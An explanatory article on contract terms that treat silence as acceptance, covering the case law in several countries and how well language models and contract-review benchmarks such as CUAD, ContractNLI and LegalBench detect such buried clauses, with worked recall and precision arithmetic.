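# Can AI contract review catch buried terms that treat silence as acceptance?

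## What is a deemed-acceptance term, and when does silence bind?

A deemed-acceptance term in a contract treats a party as having accepted something unless that party objects in a stated way within a stated time. The thing accepted may be a price rise, an invoice, a delivery, a changed specification or a new version of the contract itself. Such terms are common. In *Bundesgerichtshof entscheidet über die Erstattung von Bankgebühren*, Bonheur and Kamprolf describe one that nearly all German banks and savings banks used for changes to their conditions and fees. These terms are useful because a company with thousands of customers cannot easily collect a signature from each of them for every small change. But silence does not show whether a party agrees, does not care or never saw the term.

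Contract review means reading an agreement to find the terms that matter to one side. Lawyers and contract managers do it, and companies now give part of it to language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. They also give part of it to AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending an email or logging in to a website. Whether these systems catch a deemed-acceptance term matters most when the term is a buried clause, one placed or worded so that a reader is likely to miss it. The harm from missing one depends on the law, because courts refuse to enforce some of these terms and enforce others as written.

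### The parts of the term

The running example is an invented supply agreement of about 120 pages, or roughly 60,000 words. That is about 80,000 tokens, the units of text that a language model reads, each about three quarters of an English word. The main body covers price, delivery and liability. A schedule near the back contains this 19-word sentence among paragraphs on how to use the supplier's online portal: "A Change Notice posted to the Portal is accepted unless the Customer objects in writing within five Business Days."

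The sentence has four working parts:

- the trigger, which starts the clock: the supplier posts a change notice to the portal;
- the response window, the time within which an objection must arrive to prevent acceptance: five business days;
- the permitted way of objecting: in writing;
- the consequence: the customer has accepted the change.

Each part can cause the customer problems on its own. Posting the notice starts the clock, even if nobody at the customer opens the portal that week. Even a firm phone call to the supplier's account manager doesn't count as an objection, because objections must be in writing, and a separate notices clause may restrict "in writing" to letters sent to one address. The consequence of silence depends on what the agreement allows a change notice to change, which could be a delivery bay or the price.

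The objection window needs the most care. Suppose the customer has five business days to object, English bank holidays apply, and the supplier posts a notice on Friday 18 December 2026. If the day of posting does not count, the window closes on Tuesday 29 December, because Christmas Day is a Friday and the Boxing Day holiday moves to Monday. If the day of posting counts, the window closes on Thursday 24 December, and a customer who objects on the 29th is five days late. The rule for counting is in the definition of "Business Day" or in a clause on interpretation, perhaps a hundred pages from the schedule.

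Postbank, a German retail bank, used a gentler clause with the same structure, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice reproduced in full in case XI ZR 26/20, BGH (2021). The bank had to offer any change to its conditions in text form at least two months before the change took effect. Customers were treated as consenting unless they notified the bank of their refusal before that date. The bank also undertook to point this out specifically in each offer, and customers could leave immediately and free of charge if the change affected payment services. The supply agreement in the example has none of these protections, and its window is about an eighth as long.

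Some terms only resemble deemed acceptance. A supplier may reserve a right to change prices by its own decision, so the change does not depend on the customer's silence. In a second judgment, BGH (2021) of 8 September, the court held that a clause which did not treat the customer's silence as consent fell outside the German rule on fictitious consent. Automatic renewal, which contract-review benchmarks do include, is more similar to deemed acceptance because the contract continues unless someone gives notice. However, the date can usually be calculated from the day of signing, whereas a change notice can arrive on any day.

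### Silence as acceptance: the rule and its exceptions

By default, contract law does not treat silence as acceptance. Article 18(1) of the United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG) sets out the rule for international sales of goods: "Silence or inactivity does not in itself amount to acceptance." The article is reprinted in the digest of cases from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law commission. Oviedo Albán (2009) notes in *Art. 18 CISG–UP* that the UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for commercial contracts, define acceptance in identical terms. Bianca and Bonell (1987) explain in *Commentary On The International Sales Law* that the rule exists because a person who makes an offer and hears nothing back ordinarily has no ground for inferring agreement.

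The person making the offer also cannot avoid the rule by stating that no reply means yes. Schlechtriem (1998), in *English Commentary on the UN Convention on the International Sale of Goods*, explains that such a statement does not bind a recipient who fails to reply. Something more than silence is needed. Perales Viscasillas, in *Modification and Termination of the Contract*, applies the same rule to offers to modify an existing contract, such as a change notice. If the supplier in the example had simply emailed the customer a new price list with the words "we will treat silence as acceptance", the email would ordinarily not have changed the contract.

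The schedule makes the difference because the customer agreed to it. Butler and Mueller (2016), in *Acceptance of an Offer*, note that parties may exclude the convention's articles on acceptance or depart from them. A customer that signs the 120 pages expressly agrees, through the schedule, that its later silence will count as acceptance. Review is therefore especially useful before signature, when the customer can still strike the sentence out or lengthen the window, and its silence does not yet bind it.

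Silence can also bind without any such clause. Open Textbooks' *Exceptions* (2016) sets out the three situations listed in section 69 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of case law that American courts and lawyers often consult. In the first, a person takes the benefit of services that he could have refused and had reason to know were not free. In the second, the offer allows acceptance by silence and the silent person actually intends to accept. Williston's *The Law Of Contracts* explains that this intention is needed because silence is ambiguous even when the offer says that no reply will count as assent. In the third, earlier dealings make it reasonable to expect a person to speak up if he does not want the goods.

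The last of these easily applies to businesses. In *Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet Co. v. Holloway*, a seller's salesman had weekly opportunities to tell a customer that the seller was rejecting an order for meal, and the seller could have written or wired on any day, but it did neither. The court upheld a finding that the delay was unreasonable and that the seller's silence amounted to acceptance. Trans-Lex, a collection of principles of international commercial law, lists similar grounds for treating silence as acceptance, including when a party has begun to perform, or when a long-standing relationship, an established practice or a trade usage requires it to reject an offer it does not want. A customer that has received forty change notices without objecting, and paid the new prices each time, may therefore be building a practice that would count against it even without the schedule.

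Statutes create further exceptions. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law that American states have enacted for sales of goods, among other things. Under section 2-606, as published in the Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 2-606*, a buyer accepts goods if it "fails to make an effective rejection", but only after a reasonable opportunity to inspect them. Section 2-207 covers replies that accept an offer but add terms. Between merchants, the added terms enter the contract unless the offer ruled out additions, the terms would materially alter the deal, or the other side objects within a reasonable time. Both sections give silence a legal effect but limit it, 2-606 by requiring a chance to inspect and 2-207 by excluding material changes. The sentence in the example schedule has neither limit.

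### When hiding a term defeats it

A customer that missed the term may still argue that it was too well hidden to bind. The supplier may bury the clause in the original contract, or it may bury the later notice that starts the period for objecting.

The leading English case on the first moment is *Interfoto Picture Library Ltd v Stiletto Visual Programmes Ltd* (1987). Interfoto sent Stiletto 47 photographic transparencies with a delivery note that carried nine printed conditions. Condition 2 charged a holding fee of £5 per transparency for every day after the fourteenth. Stiletto had not dealt with Interfoto before and did not read the conditions. It returned the transparencies about four weeks after delivery, and Interfoto billed it £3,783.50. The trial judge ruled for Interfoto, but the Court of Appeal reversed him. It held that a party relying on a particularly onerous or unusual condition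 must bring it fairly to the other side's attention, and that Interfoto had not done so for condition 2, which Lord Justice Bingham called an "unreasonable and extortionate clause".

Both parties were companies, so the protection does not depend on being a consumer, but it is narrow. Bingham assumed, with some reluctance, that the fee would have been enforceable if Interfoto had brought it fully and fairly to Stiletto's attention, so the court decided the case on the term's prominence and left open whether the fee was fair. Stiletto had also signed nothing, whereas the customer in the example signed, and English law ordinarily holds a party to a contract it has signed whether or not it read the document. The customer would have to persuade a court that a five-day window for change notices is so onerous or unusual that a signature on 120 pages does not cover it. That argument is hopeless if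 change notices can only move a delivery slot, and better but far from safe if they can double the price.

The useful authority for the second moment comes from the building industry. Under the Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996, a contractor in the United Kingdom can send the employer a notice of the sum it considers due. The employer must then pay that sum unless it serves a "pay less notice" in time, stating a lower figure and how the employer calculated it. This arrangement has the same four parts as the example, but a statute sets the window, and silence creates a debt instead of changing the contract.

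In *Caledonian Modular Ltd v Mar City Developments Ltd*, Mr Justice Coulson (2015) had to decide whether one email had started the time limit for answering a payment application. Caledonian, the contractor, had applied for £1,518,260.12 on 30 January 2015. Six days later, Mar City answered with a valid payless notice that cut the figure to £6,317.07. On 13 February, during an exchange about scaffolding costs, Caledonian sent an email that ended by saying it had updated its account "as attached". The three attachments repeated the January claim and added £6,643 for extra equipment hire, and one still had the January application's number. Mar City's commercial manager asked whether the papers were just an update for information. Four days later, Caledonian replied that they were an update of the account and did not suggest that they were a new claim. In March it invoiced Mar City for £1,524,903.37.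 It later argued that the February papers had been a fresh application, that Mar City had missed the deadline for answering them, and that the whole sum was therefore due whatever the work was worth.

An adjudicator accepted this, but Coulson did not. Nothing in the papers identified them as an application for payment, and they came in the middle of a 28-day payment cycle. He held that an employer who faces full liability for staying silent must have "reasonable notice that the payment period has been triggered". Otherwise, he warned, contractors would send new claims every few days in the hope that the employer would eventually "take his eye off the ball". Although he did not have computers in mind, he was describing flooding, the practice of adding text or documents so that the relevant one is harder to find.

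Later courts took the same approach. In Henia Investments v Beck Interiors, as Mondaq recounts, the court required payment notices to be unambiguous as well as clear, and a 2016 judgment in the Jawaby case confirmed this. *To be clear* (Drummond, 2016) describes Jawaby as the latest in a year of "smash and grab" claims, the trade's name for attempts to collect a full sum because the other party missed a reply. These cases offer limited protection to the customer in the supply agreement, because Coulson relied on the purpose of the 1996 Act and on the fact that the papers were not clearly identified. A document headed "Change Notice 14" gives clear notice on its face, and the customer would struggle to argue otherwise merely because the supplier posted it to the portal alongside three hundred delivery reports.

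German law goes further for consumers. Under section 308 no. 5 of the German Civil Code (BGB), a clause in standard terms that treats a customer's conduct as a declaration is ineffective unless it meets two conditions. The customer must have a reasonable time to make an express declaration, and the business must undertake to draw special attention, at the start of that time, to what the conduct will mean. The Postbank clause provided for both, with a two-month period and a special warning. The BGH still struck it down under section 307, which prohibits unreasonable disadvantage, and held that a clause must pass that test even if it satisfies section 308 no. 5.

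The court reasoned that ordinary contract law requires a customer to accept a change, whereas this clause treated silence as acceptance, so a consumer had to act to stop a change rather than to approve it. The clause applied whatever the reason for the silence, which the court said could be lethargy, lack of interest, intellectual overload, illness or real agreement. Because the clause set no limit on what could change, in practice it let the bank remake the contract unilaterally, above all against inexperienced customers. A second clause, which treated silence as acceptance of changes to fees for the bank's main services, failed for a similar reason. The court left room for narrower terms, saying that carefully limited wording could meet a business's legitimate interest in simple administration.

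### Why a business gets less help

PayTechLaw's *Fee and contract amendment clauses in bank GTCs invalid* stresses that the ruling concerned only dealings with consumers. Under section 310 of the BGB, section 308 no. 5 does not apply to contracts with traders. The test of unreasonable disadvantage still applies, but a court must take account of commercial customs and practices. Section 305c also excludes from a contract any standard term so unusual, judged partly by the document's appearance, that the other party need not expect it. Section 310 leaves that rule in place for traders. A German customer with the example agreement could invoke it against a sentence hidden among portal instructions, but would have to show that a business in its trade had no reason to expect such a term.

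The law treats businesses differently because it assumes they can read what they sign, take advice and bargain, and that they see similar paperwork often enough to know what to look for. Commerce also depends more on quick certainty, which is why trade usage and past dealings count as reasons to speak up. These assumptions may not fit a small company facing a large supplier's 120 pages, but they mean that a business usually has to protect itself by objecting in time. The rules on surprising terms can help it afterwards, but only through a dispute it may lose.

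### What a reviewer has to do

Whether the reviewer is a lawyer, a language model or an agent, the reviewer must read the text, find the clause, recognize that silence will bind, and object before the deadline.

A language model can review only what fits in its context window, which is the largest amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can take in at once. An agreement of 80,000 tokens fits easily into a window of 200,000, but the agreement together with two years of portal notices and emails may not. Software then has to select which parts the model sees, and the model can't catch a clause that the selection leaves out. Even when all the text fits, the model may not use every part of it equally well.

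Researchers measure finding the clause more than any other step, and the measures are easy to confuse. For example, a reviewer might check 100 supply agreements, 10 of which contain a deemed-acceptance term, and flag 17.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term present | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Term absent | 9 | 81 | 90 |

Recall is the share of the terms present that the reviewer finds, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The miss rate is the share it misses, 20%. Precision is the share of the reviewer's alarms that are correct, 8 of 17, or about 47%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless contracts that the reviewer flags, 9 of 90, or 10%. A reviewer that flagged nothing would be right about 90 of the 100 agreements, so overall accuracy can be high even when recall is zero.

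Precision also depends on how rare the term is. If the same reviewer, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, checks 1,000 agreements of which 10 contain the term, it still finds 8 but raises 99 false alarms among the other 990, so precision drops to about 7%. Someone then has to check about thirteen alarms to find each real term. A lawyer in that position starts to skim, which is the problem the software was supposed to solve.

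The results of a review depend heavily on what the reviewer is asked to find. A named search specifies the kind of clause, such as any term that treats silence as acceptance. In an open search, the reviewer is asked only to report whatever is wrong or unusual. Most people who give an AI system a long agreement do not yet know what is in it, so an open search is the more natural request.

A reviewer can find the words of a term without seeing that silence will bind. The example sentence is fairly easy to recognize because it contains "accepted" and "unless". But a drafter could write that a change notice "takes effect on the sixth Business Day save where the Customer has served a Dispute Notice", without mentioning silence or acceptance. A reviewer could quote this sentence accurately in a summary of the portal rules without telling the customer that it has five days to act. Mar City's manager,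 by contrast, did not know what the February papers were, but he saw that they might matter and asked.

Objecting in time is the only step that changes the customer's legal position once the contract is in force. It requires someone to notice the posting, count the days correctly, decide whether the change is unwelcome and send the objection in the permitted form. How well AI agents handle such deadlines is a question of its own, but simple arithmetic shows why a good score for finding clauses is not enough. The chance of complete success is the product of the chances at each step, each taken on the condition that the earlier ones succeeded:

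P(objection in time) = P(read) × P(find, if read) × P(understand, if found) × P(object, if understood)

If reading is certain to succeed, recall is the 80% from the table, and each of the last two steps is assumed to succeed 90% of the time, the chance that every step succeeds is about 65%. A customer has to find and understand the clause only once, preferably before signing, but has to catch every notice. An agent with a 95% chance of handling each notice correctly, independently of the others, has only about a 54% chance of handling twelve in a row correctly.

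## Do the standard contract-review benchmarks test for such terms?

The 80% recall in the worked example was invented. The first place to look for a measured figure is the public benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with an answer key. The best-known contract benchmarks, CUAD, ContractNLI and LegalBench, have no category for deemed acceptance, but each includes something similar, such as automatic renewal or acceptance by using a website. How well a score predicts performance on the portal sentence depends on how similar the tested term is and how much text the model had to read in the test.

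### CUAD: finding a clause in a whole contract

Contract lawyers spend much of their time looking for a few important passages in a long document. The Atticus Project, a non-profit of legal experts, built CUAD with machine-learning researchers to test whether software could do this. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) covers 510 contracts of 25 types, including 18 supply agreements, with lengths from a few pages to well over a hundred. Law students marked 13,101 clauses under 41 categories, such as governing law, exclusivity and caps on liability, and experienced lawyers checked their work.

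In each CUAD test, the model receives a contract and the name and a short description of one category. It must mark the start and end of any passage that belongs to the category, or return nothing if there is none. CUAD therefore tests whether a model can find what it has been told to look for. Models in 2021 could not process a whole contract at once, so they read it in segments. More than 99% of the resulting training examples contained nothing to mark, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that models trained on them without adjustment typically learn to return nothing every time.

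CUAD's labelled clauses make up about 10% of an average contract, or about 0.25% per category. In the 60,000-word supply agreement, 0.25% would be 150 words. The deemed-acceptance sentence has 19 words, about an eighth of that.

A marked passage counts as correct if its words overlap enough with the passage in the answer key. The measure is the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of different words that the two passages share, divided by the number of different words in the two together:

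J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The pass mark is 0.5. The example sentence contains 18 different words, because "the" occurs twice. A model that marked only "A Change Notice posted to the Portal is accepted unless the Customer objects" would share 12 of the 18 and score 0.67. It would pass despite omitting the five-day deadline and the requirement to object in writing, the two details the customer most needs. A model that marked the whole surrounding paragraph of portal instructions, with perhaps 60 different words, would score 0.30 and fail, although a lawyer who read that paragraph would see the sentence. Recall on CUAD can therefore overstate or understate how useful a model's review is.

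The model gives each answer a confidence level. Testers can raise recall by accepting less confident answers, but this also produces more false alarms. DeBERTa-xlarge, the best of the ten models in the 2021 tests, had a precision of 44.0% at 80% recall, so a lawyer would have read about five irrelevant passages for every four relevant ones. Its precision dropped to 17.8% at 90% recall, or between four and five irrelevant passages for each relevant one. The other nine models scored zero at 90% recall.

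Those figures are out of date, because the models were far smaller than current ones and ContractEval has since tested newer models on CUAD's categories. Two of the 2021 findings still matter for deemed acceptance. First, the models depended heavily on labelled examples. Training one of them on ten times as many contracts raised its overall score, which combines precision and recall, from 27.6% to 42.6%. A model of that kind could not learn a category that nobody had labelled. A current model can search for any clause that a user describes, but without labelled clauses nobody can check how many it missed. Second, scores ranged from about 20% to nearly 100% depending on the category, so the average over CUAD's 41 categories is a poor guide to how well a model would find a type of clause outside them, such as deemed acceptance.

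### The nearest CUAD categories

CUAD's closest categories to deemed acceptance are Renewal Term, which includes automatic extensions, and Notice to Terminate Renewal, which covers the notice needed to stop one. One contract in the collection continues from year to year unless either party gives written notice at least six months before the current term ends. This clause has all four parts of a deemed-acceptance term: a trigger (the approaching end date), a deadline (six months before that date), a required form of objection (written notice), and a consequence of silence (another year).

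The consequence is milder, however, because a customer that forgets to give notice is stuck for a year with terms it has already accepted, whereas a customer that overlooks a change notice gets terms it has never seen. Renewal clauses are also easier to find, because drafters usually put them under a heading such as "Term" and use familiar wording. A model that reliably finds these clauses may still overlook an unusual sentence that gives silence an effect when it appears among instructions for a website.

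Two other categories are partly relevant. Cap on Liability includes time limits for bringing claims, so it covers some clauses under which a party loses a right by waiting too long. Price Restriction covers limits on a party's freedom to raise or lower prices, which a customer would want to know about before worrying about change notices. But when the researchers randomly split the contracts into training and test sets, the test set contained no examples of Price Restriction, so they left the category out of the results.

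If a model marked the portal sentence under Notice to Terminate Renewal, the mark would count as a false alarm and lower the model's score, even though the warning would be useful.

All 510 contracts come from companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe such contracts as more complicated and more heavily negotiated than contracts in general. A careful negotiator would strike out a five-day deemed-acceptance term, so such terms may be rarer in this collection than in suppliers' standard forms. Adding a category for them would also be expensive. The students each had 70 to 100 hours of training and ran keyword searches for clauses they had missed on the first reading. The team then used a commercial AI tool to look for more. The researchers put the value of the labelling at over $2 million.

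### ContractNLI: deciding what a contract provides

Koreeda and Manning (2021) point out in *ContractNLI* that datasets such as CUAD show only which kinds of terms a contract contains, not what each term provides. Their benchmark applies natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text supports another, to whole contracts.

The model receives a contract and a one-sentence statement about it, called a hypothesis. It must label the hypothesis as entailed by the contract, contradicted by it or not mentioned in it. For the first two labels, it must also identify the sentences or list items that justify its answer. Testers score the label and this evidence separately. The collection consists of 607 non-disclosure agreements, and the same 17 hypotheses apply to each.

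None of the 17 concerns silence. The closest are these:

- the receiving party must notify the other party if the law compels it to disclose confidential information;
- the disclosing party must expressly identify all confidential information;
- confidential information may include information conveyed verbally;
- some obligations may survive the end of the agreement.

The hypothesis on compelled disclosure concerns a duty to speak, but it has no deadline after which silence binds anyone. The hypothesis on verbal information can involve a similar deadline. A non-disclosure agreement may protect spoken information only if the speaker confirms it in writing within, say, 30 days, so a speaker who stays silent loses the protection. But the correct label depends only on whether spoken information can be confidential at all, so a model can choose it without detecting the deadline.

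ContractNLI's format would suit deemed acceptance well. A researcher could add an eighteenth hypothesis, such as "The Customer's failure to object can count as acceptance of a change", and label a set of supply agreements for it. The "not mentioned" label would also show how often a model reports such a term in an agreement that has none. Currently, ContractNLI tests understanding of other subjects, in much shorter documents. Its agreements average about 2,250 tokens, and the longest in the training set has 11,503. The example agreement has 80,000 tokens, about 35 times the average.

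The best model in 2021 gave the right label 89.2% of the time, but it did much worse on contradicted hypotheses, which were much rarer than entailed ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.41 for contradicted hypotheses and 0.86 for entailed ones. In a separate experiment, Koreeda and Manning gave a model the correct evidence so that it didn't have to search, and its F1 score for contradictions rose from 0.49 to 0.66. Search was therefore part of the difficulty, but the model still made many mistakes when given the right sentences. This supports treating "find" and "understand" as separate steps, either of which can fail.

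### Rules that an exception reverses

The models had particular difficulty with what Koreeda and Manning call negation by exception, where a contract states a general rule and then reverses it for certain cases. In their example, a clause forbids a party to disclose information to anyone "except its employees or partners". The party may therefore tell an employee, although the opening words suggest otherwise.

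Deemed-acceptance terms use the same device. In the portal sentence, the rule is that the notice binds the customer, and the exception is a written objection within five business days. The sentence contradicts the hypothesis "A change takes effect only if the Customer agrees to it," because a customer that does nothing is still bound by the change. A model that gives too much weight to "unless the Customer objects" could conclude that the customer controls the outcome and label the hypothesis as entailed.

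A reviewer is more likely to miss an exception that is far from the rule. Suppose clause 14 of the supply agreement requires both parties to sign a change before it binds either of them, "except as the Schedules provide", and the exception is near the back, among the portal instructions. A reviewer that reads only clause 14 will quote the contract accurately but wrongly assure the customer that no change can bind it without its signature.

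To measure the effect, Koreeda and Manning separated cases where the correct label was the usual one for that hypothesis from cases where it was the rarer one. The model got 77% of the rarer labels right when there was no exception in the same sentence or list item, and 40% when there was one. For exceptions elsewhere in the contract, the figure fell from 72% to zero. Accuracy on the usual labels stayed at 90% or above. The model had apparently learned the usual answer for each hypothesis and kept giving it when an exception made it wrong.

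The zero needs caution because it probably rests on about four cases or fewer. The analysis covered 61 contracts and 17 hypotheses, which gives at most 1,037 pairs. Distant exceptions occurred in about 7% of pairs, and the rarer label was correct in 6% of those. The model was also a version of BERT, a language model from 2018, and current models may handle exceptions far better. The result is most useful as a guide to what a test of deemed acceptance should contain: agreements in which a reassuring general rule appears early and the exception appears much later.

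Koreeda and Manning also expected models to have trouble when the answer depended on a definition elsewhere in the contract, as the deadline in the example depends on "Business Day". They didn't find any. However, the usual label was correct in every such case they examined, so a model could have answered correctly by predicting that label without using the definition.

### LegalBench: classifying a short excerpt

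*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) is the most widely quoted of the three benchmarks in comparisons of current models, and the least like a search through a contract. Its 162 tasks come from 36 sources, with contributions from practising lawyers and legal scholars. They range from recalling a rule of procedure to deciding whether evidence is hearsay, and nearly three quarters involve interpreting a legal text. In most tasks the model receives instructions and a short text, and returns "yes", "no" or a label from a fixed list.

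Thirty-eight of the tasks reuse CUAD, but the model receives a single clause instead of a contract and must decide whether it belongs to a given category. Half the clauses do, and the rest are drawn at random from other categories. The excerpts average 55 words in the Renewal Term task and 57 in the task on notice to terminate renewal. Fourteen more tasks turn ContractNLI's hypotheses into yes-or-no questions about excerpts that average 60 to 84 words, depending on the task. Guha and colleagues explain that the first set of tasks excludes longer documents because most language models could read only a few pages when the project began.

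Some of the tasks from merger agreements test a response window called the matching period, which is the number of days a buyer has to improve its bid after a rival makes a better offer. A buyer that lets the period pass may lose the deal, but its silence does not commit it to new terms.

### Acceptance by using a website

The unfair_tos task comes closest to testing for deemed acceptance. The model receives one sentence from an online platform's terms of service, 34 words long on average, and must assign it to one of eight types of potentially unfair clause or to "other". The sentences come from CLAUDETTE, an earlier project to detect unfair consumer terms automatically, for which Lippi, Palka and colleagues (2018) labelled the terms of 50 platforms, including Airbnb, Facebook and Spotify. Of 12,011 sentences, 1,032 contained a potentially unfair clause.

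Two of the eight types are relevant. A "contract by using" clause binds consumers to the terms because they use the service, even if they never click "I agree". Lippi and colleagues found 117 of these, in 48 of the 50 documents. A "unilateral change" clause lets the provider amend the terms or the service, and they found 188 of these, in 49 documents. Neither type is exactly deemed acceptance, because acceptance under a contract-by-using clause follows from something the customer does, and a provider with a unilateral-change clause may not need acceptance at all.

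The distinction can matter little in practice. One sentence in unfair_tos provides that if an Airbnb user does not end the agreement before revised terms take effect, continued use of the platform "will constitute acceptance of the revised terms". The revision starts a window that runs until the effective date, and the user can object only by leaving. Acceptance still requires continued use, but a company that places all its orders through a supplier's portal cannot easily stop using it, so for that company this sentence would work almost exactly like the one in the example schedule. It is the closest match to a deemed-acceptance term among the sentences printed in LegalBench's paper, but it has no label of its own.

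The label that the Airbnb sentence does have appears to be wrong. The paper lists it under "choice of law" and lists a clause on binding arbitration under "contract by using". The published counts suggest that whoever prepared the tables systematically mixed up the label names. LegalBench's test set supposedly has 98 arbitration clauses and 15 contract-by-using clauses, whereas the original CLAUDETTE data has 44 and 117. If the error is only in the printed tables, scores on the task are unaffected, but if it is also in the answer key, a model loses a point for labeling the Airbnb sentence correctly.

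CLAUDETTE's own tests were in one respect more realistic than unfair_tos, because the software had to check every sentence of a document it had not seen in training. The best combination of methods found about 80% of the potentially unfair clauses, with a precision of about 83%. Unilateral change was the hardest type, at 76.6%. The software relied heavily on typical word pairs such as "sole discretion", "any time" and "reserves the". The portal sentence contains none of the pairs that the researchers list, so this kind of detector would have had little basis for flagging it. A current language model does not depend on a fixed list of phrases, but its score on clauses with such obvious signals may still overstate its ability to find clauses without them.

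### What a score of 88% covers

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, runs LegalBench on new models and publishes the results. In Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), updated on 13 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 is first with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. The top twenty models are within three percentage points of each other. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 82.21%, only about six points below Claude Fable 5, despite almost two years of rapid progress in other areas.

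These scores combine many kinds of legal work. One of Vals AI's sample questions asks where the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements, which tests memory of American law. In a plain average of 162 tasks, unfair_tos and the two renewal tasks together account for less than two percentage points. A model could fail all three and remain near the top half of the table, so readers cannot tell from the overall score how well a model recognizes even the terms most similar to deemed acceptance.

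A bigger limitation is that the test texts are short. Most models on Vals AI's table use about 750 to 2,500 tokens per test, while the example agreement has 80,000. The model never has to search for the clause, because someone has already extracted it and asked about it.

Rarity also lowers precision, and more so here than in the example of 1,000 agreements. Suppose a model classifies 95% of short excerpts correctly, whether or not they contain the term. On a balanced test like LegalBench's renewal tasks, 95% of its alarms are correct. But the 60,000-word agreement contains about 1,090 excerpts of 55 words, and only one includes the deemed-acceptance sentence. The model still has a 95% chance of flagging that one, but it also flags about 54 harmless excerpts, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

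The real agreement may be harder still, because LegalBench's negative examples are random clauses on other subjects, such as insurance or audit rights, which are easy to tell apart from a renewal clause. In the agreement, the sentences around the portal sentence also mention notices, postings, customers and business days. A model may mistake them for the target clause, or miss that clause because it resembles them.

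A current model can read the whole agreement at once instead of making a thousand separate decisions. It then has to pick out one sentence from 80,000 tokens and connect it with the definition of "Business Day" and the clause on notices elsewhere in the agreement. Excerpt tests don't measure this ability. A low score on excerpts would still be a bad sign, since a model that can't recognize a clause in 55 words is unlikely to recognize it in 60,000, but a high score would rule out only that one cause of failure.

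In all three benchmarks, the tester also decides in advance what the model should look for. The CLAUSE benchmark, built from contracts that researchers have altered, comes closer to an open search. The table lists what the three standard benchmarks would need before their scores could show how well a model detects a buried deemed-acceptance term.

| Benchmark | What the model reads | Nearest category | Missing element |
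|---|---|---|---|
| CUAD | Whole contracts, from a few pages to over 100 | Renewal Term; Notice to Terminate Renewal | Silence that changes the terms, and a window that opens whenever a notice arrives |
| ContractNLI | Whole non-disclosure agreements, about 2,250 tokens on average | Verbal information; notice of compelled disclosure | Any hypothesis about failing to object, and documents long enough to bury a clause |
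| LegalBench, renewal tasks | One clause, about 55 words on average | The same two renewal categories as CUAD | Silence that changes the terms, and any search through a contract |
| LegalBench, unfair_tos | One sentence, 34 words on average | Contract by using; unilateral change | A separate label for acceptance by silence, contracts between businesses, and any search |

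## How often do models miss a clause they are told to find?

Searching for a named kind of clause is easier than an open search, so the results show roughly the best a customer can hope for. In a 2025 comparison of 19 models on CUAD's contracts, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly reported a clause as absent about once in 90 times. Under a stricter definition of finding a clause, it failed on nearly three clauses in ten in the same tests.

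### Nineteen models, one question at a time

The comparison comes from *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested four proprietary models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) and 15 open ones, counting variants of the same model separately. A law firm can download an open model and run it on its own computers, without sending clients' documents to anyone else. The open models tested were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

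Each prompt contained a whole contract and one CUAD question, such as "What is the notice period required to terminate renewal?" The model had to act as an assistant to senior lawyers and copy out the exact sentences that addressed the question, or reply "No related clause."

The longest contract had about 301,000 characters, or very roughly 75,000 tokens, which is close to the length of the example supply agreement, but most were much shorter. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (Tekin, 2026) sorted the same 102 test contracts by length, and 81 of them had no more than about 10,500 words, less than a fifth of the example's 60,000. ContractEval's averages therefore mostly describe contracts with much less text to search than the example.

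Liu and colleagues report 4,128 questions, but 41 questions about each of 102 contracts make 4,182, which is also the number Tekin counted in the published test file. The reported figure probably has two digits swapped. In 1,244 of the 4,182 cases (30%), the contract contains the requested kind of clause. In the other 2,938, the right answer is "No related clause."

### What the 1.1% is a share of

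Liu and colleagues report how often each model replied "no related clause" when there was one. They define this rate as a proportion of "test cases", which could mean all 4,182 questions or only the 1,244 with a related clause. If it means all the questions, a rate of 1.1% would be 46 missed clauses, or 3.7% of those present.

The study's worst result shows that its rates must be shares of the clauses present, not of all the questions. A compressed version of the open model Qwen3 8B had a rate of 30.6%. If that were a share of all the questions, the model would have missed about 1,280 clauses, more than the test contains. It also quoted about 35% of the clauses in full, so it can't have missed more than about 810. The rate is therefore a miss rate in the sense used here, although it counts only cases where the model said outright that the clause wasn't there.

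The 35% does not appear in the study, but it follows from two scores that do. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) with equal weight, and F2 gives recall more weight. Rearranging their definitions gives:

1/P + 1/R = 2/F1

1/P + 4/R = 5/F2

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 3/R = 5/F2 − 2/F1. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an F1 of 0.497 and an F2 of 0.604, 3/R is 8.28 − 4.02 = 4.25, so recall is about 71%. The last three columns of the table come from the same calculation and the counts of 1,244 and 2,938.

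| Model | False "no related clause" | F1 | Clauses quoted in full | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 0.497 | 71% | 38% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 0.523 | 62% | 45% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 0.641 | 69% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.2% | 0.644 | 70% | 59% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 0.392 | 36% | 44% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8% | 0.530 | 41% | 74% | 6% |
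| Qwen3 8B, compressed (AWQ) | 30.6% | 0.475 | 35% | 73% | 6% |

### Why a model that rarely says "nothing here" can score badly

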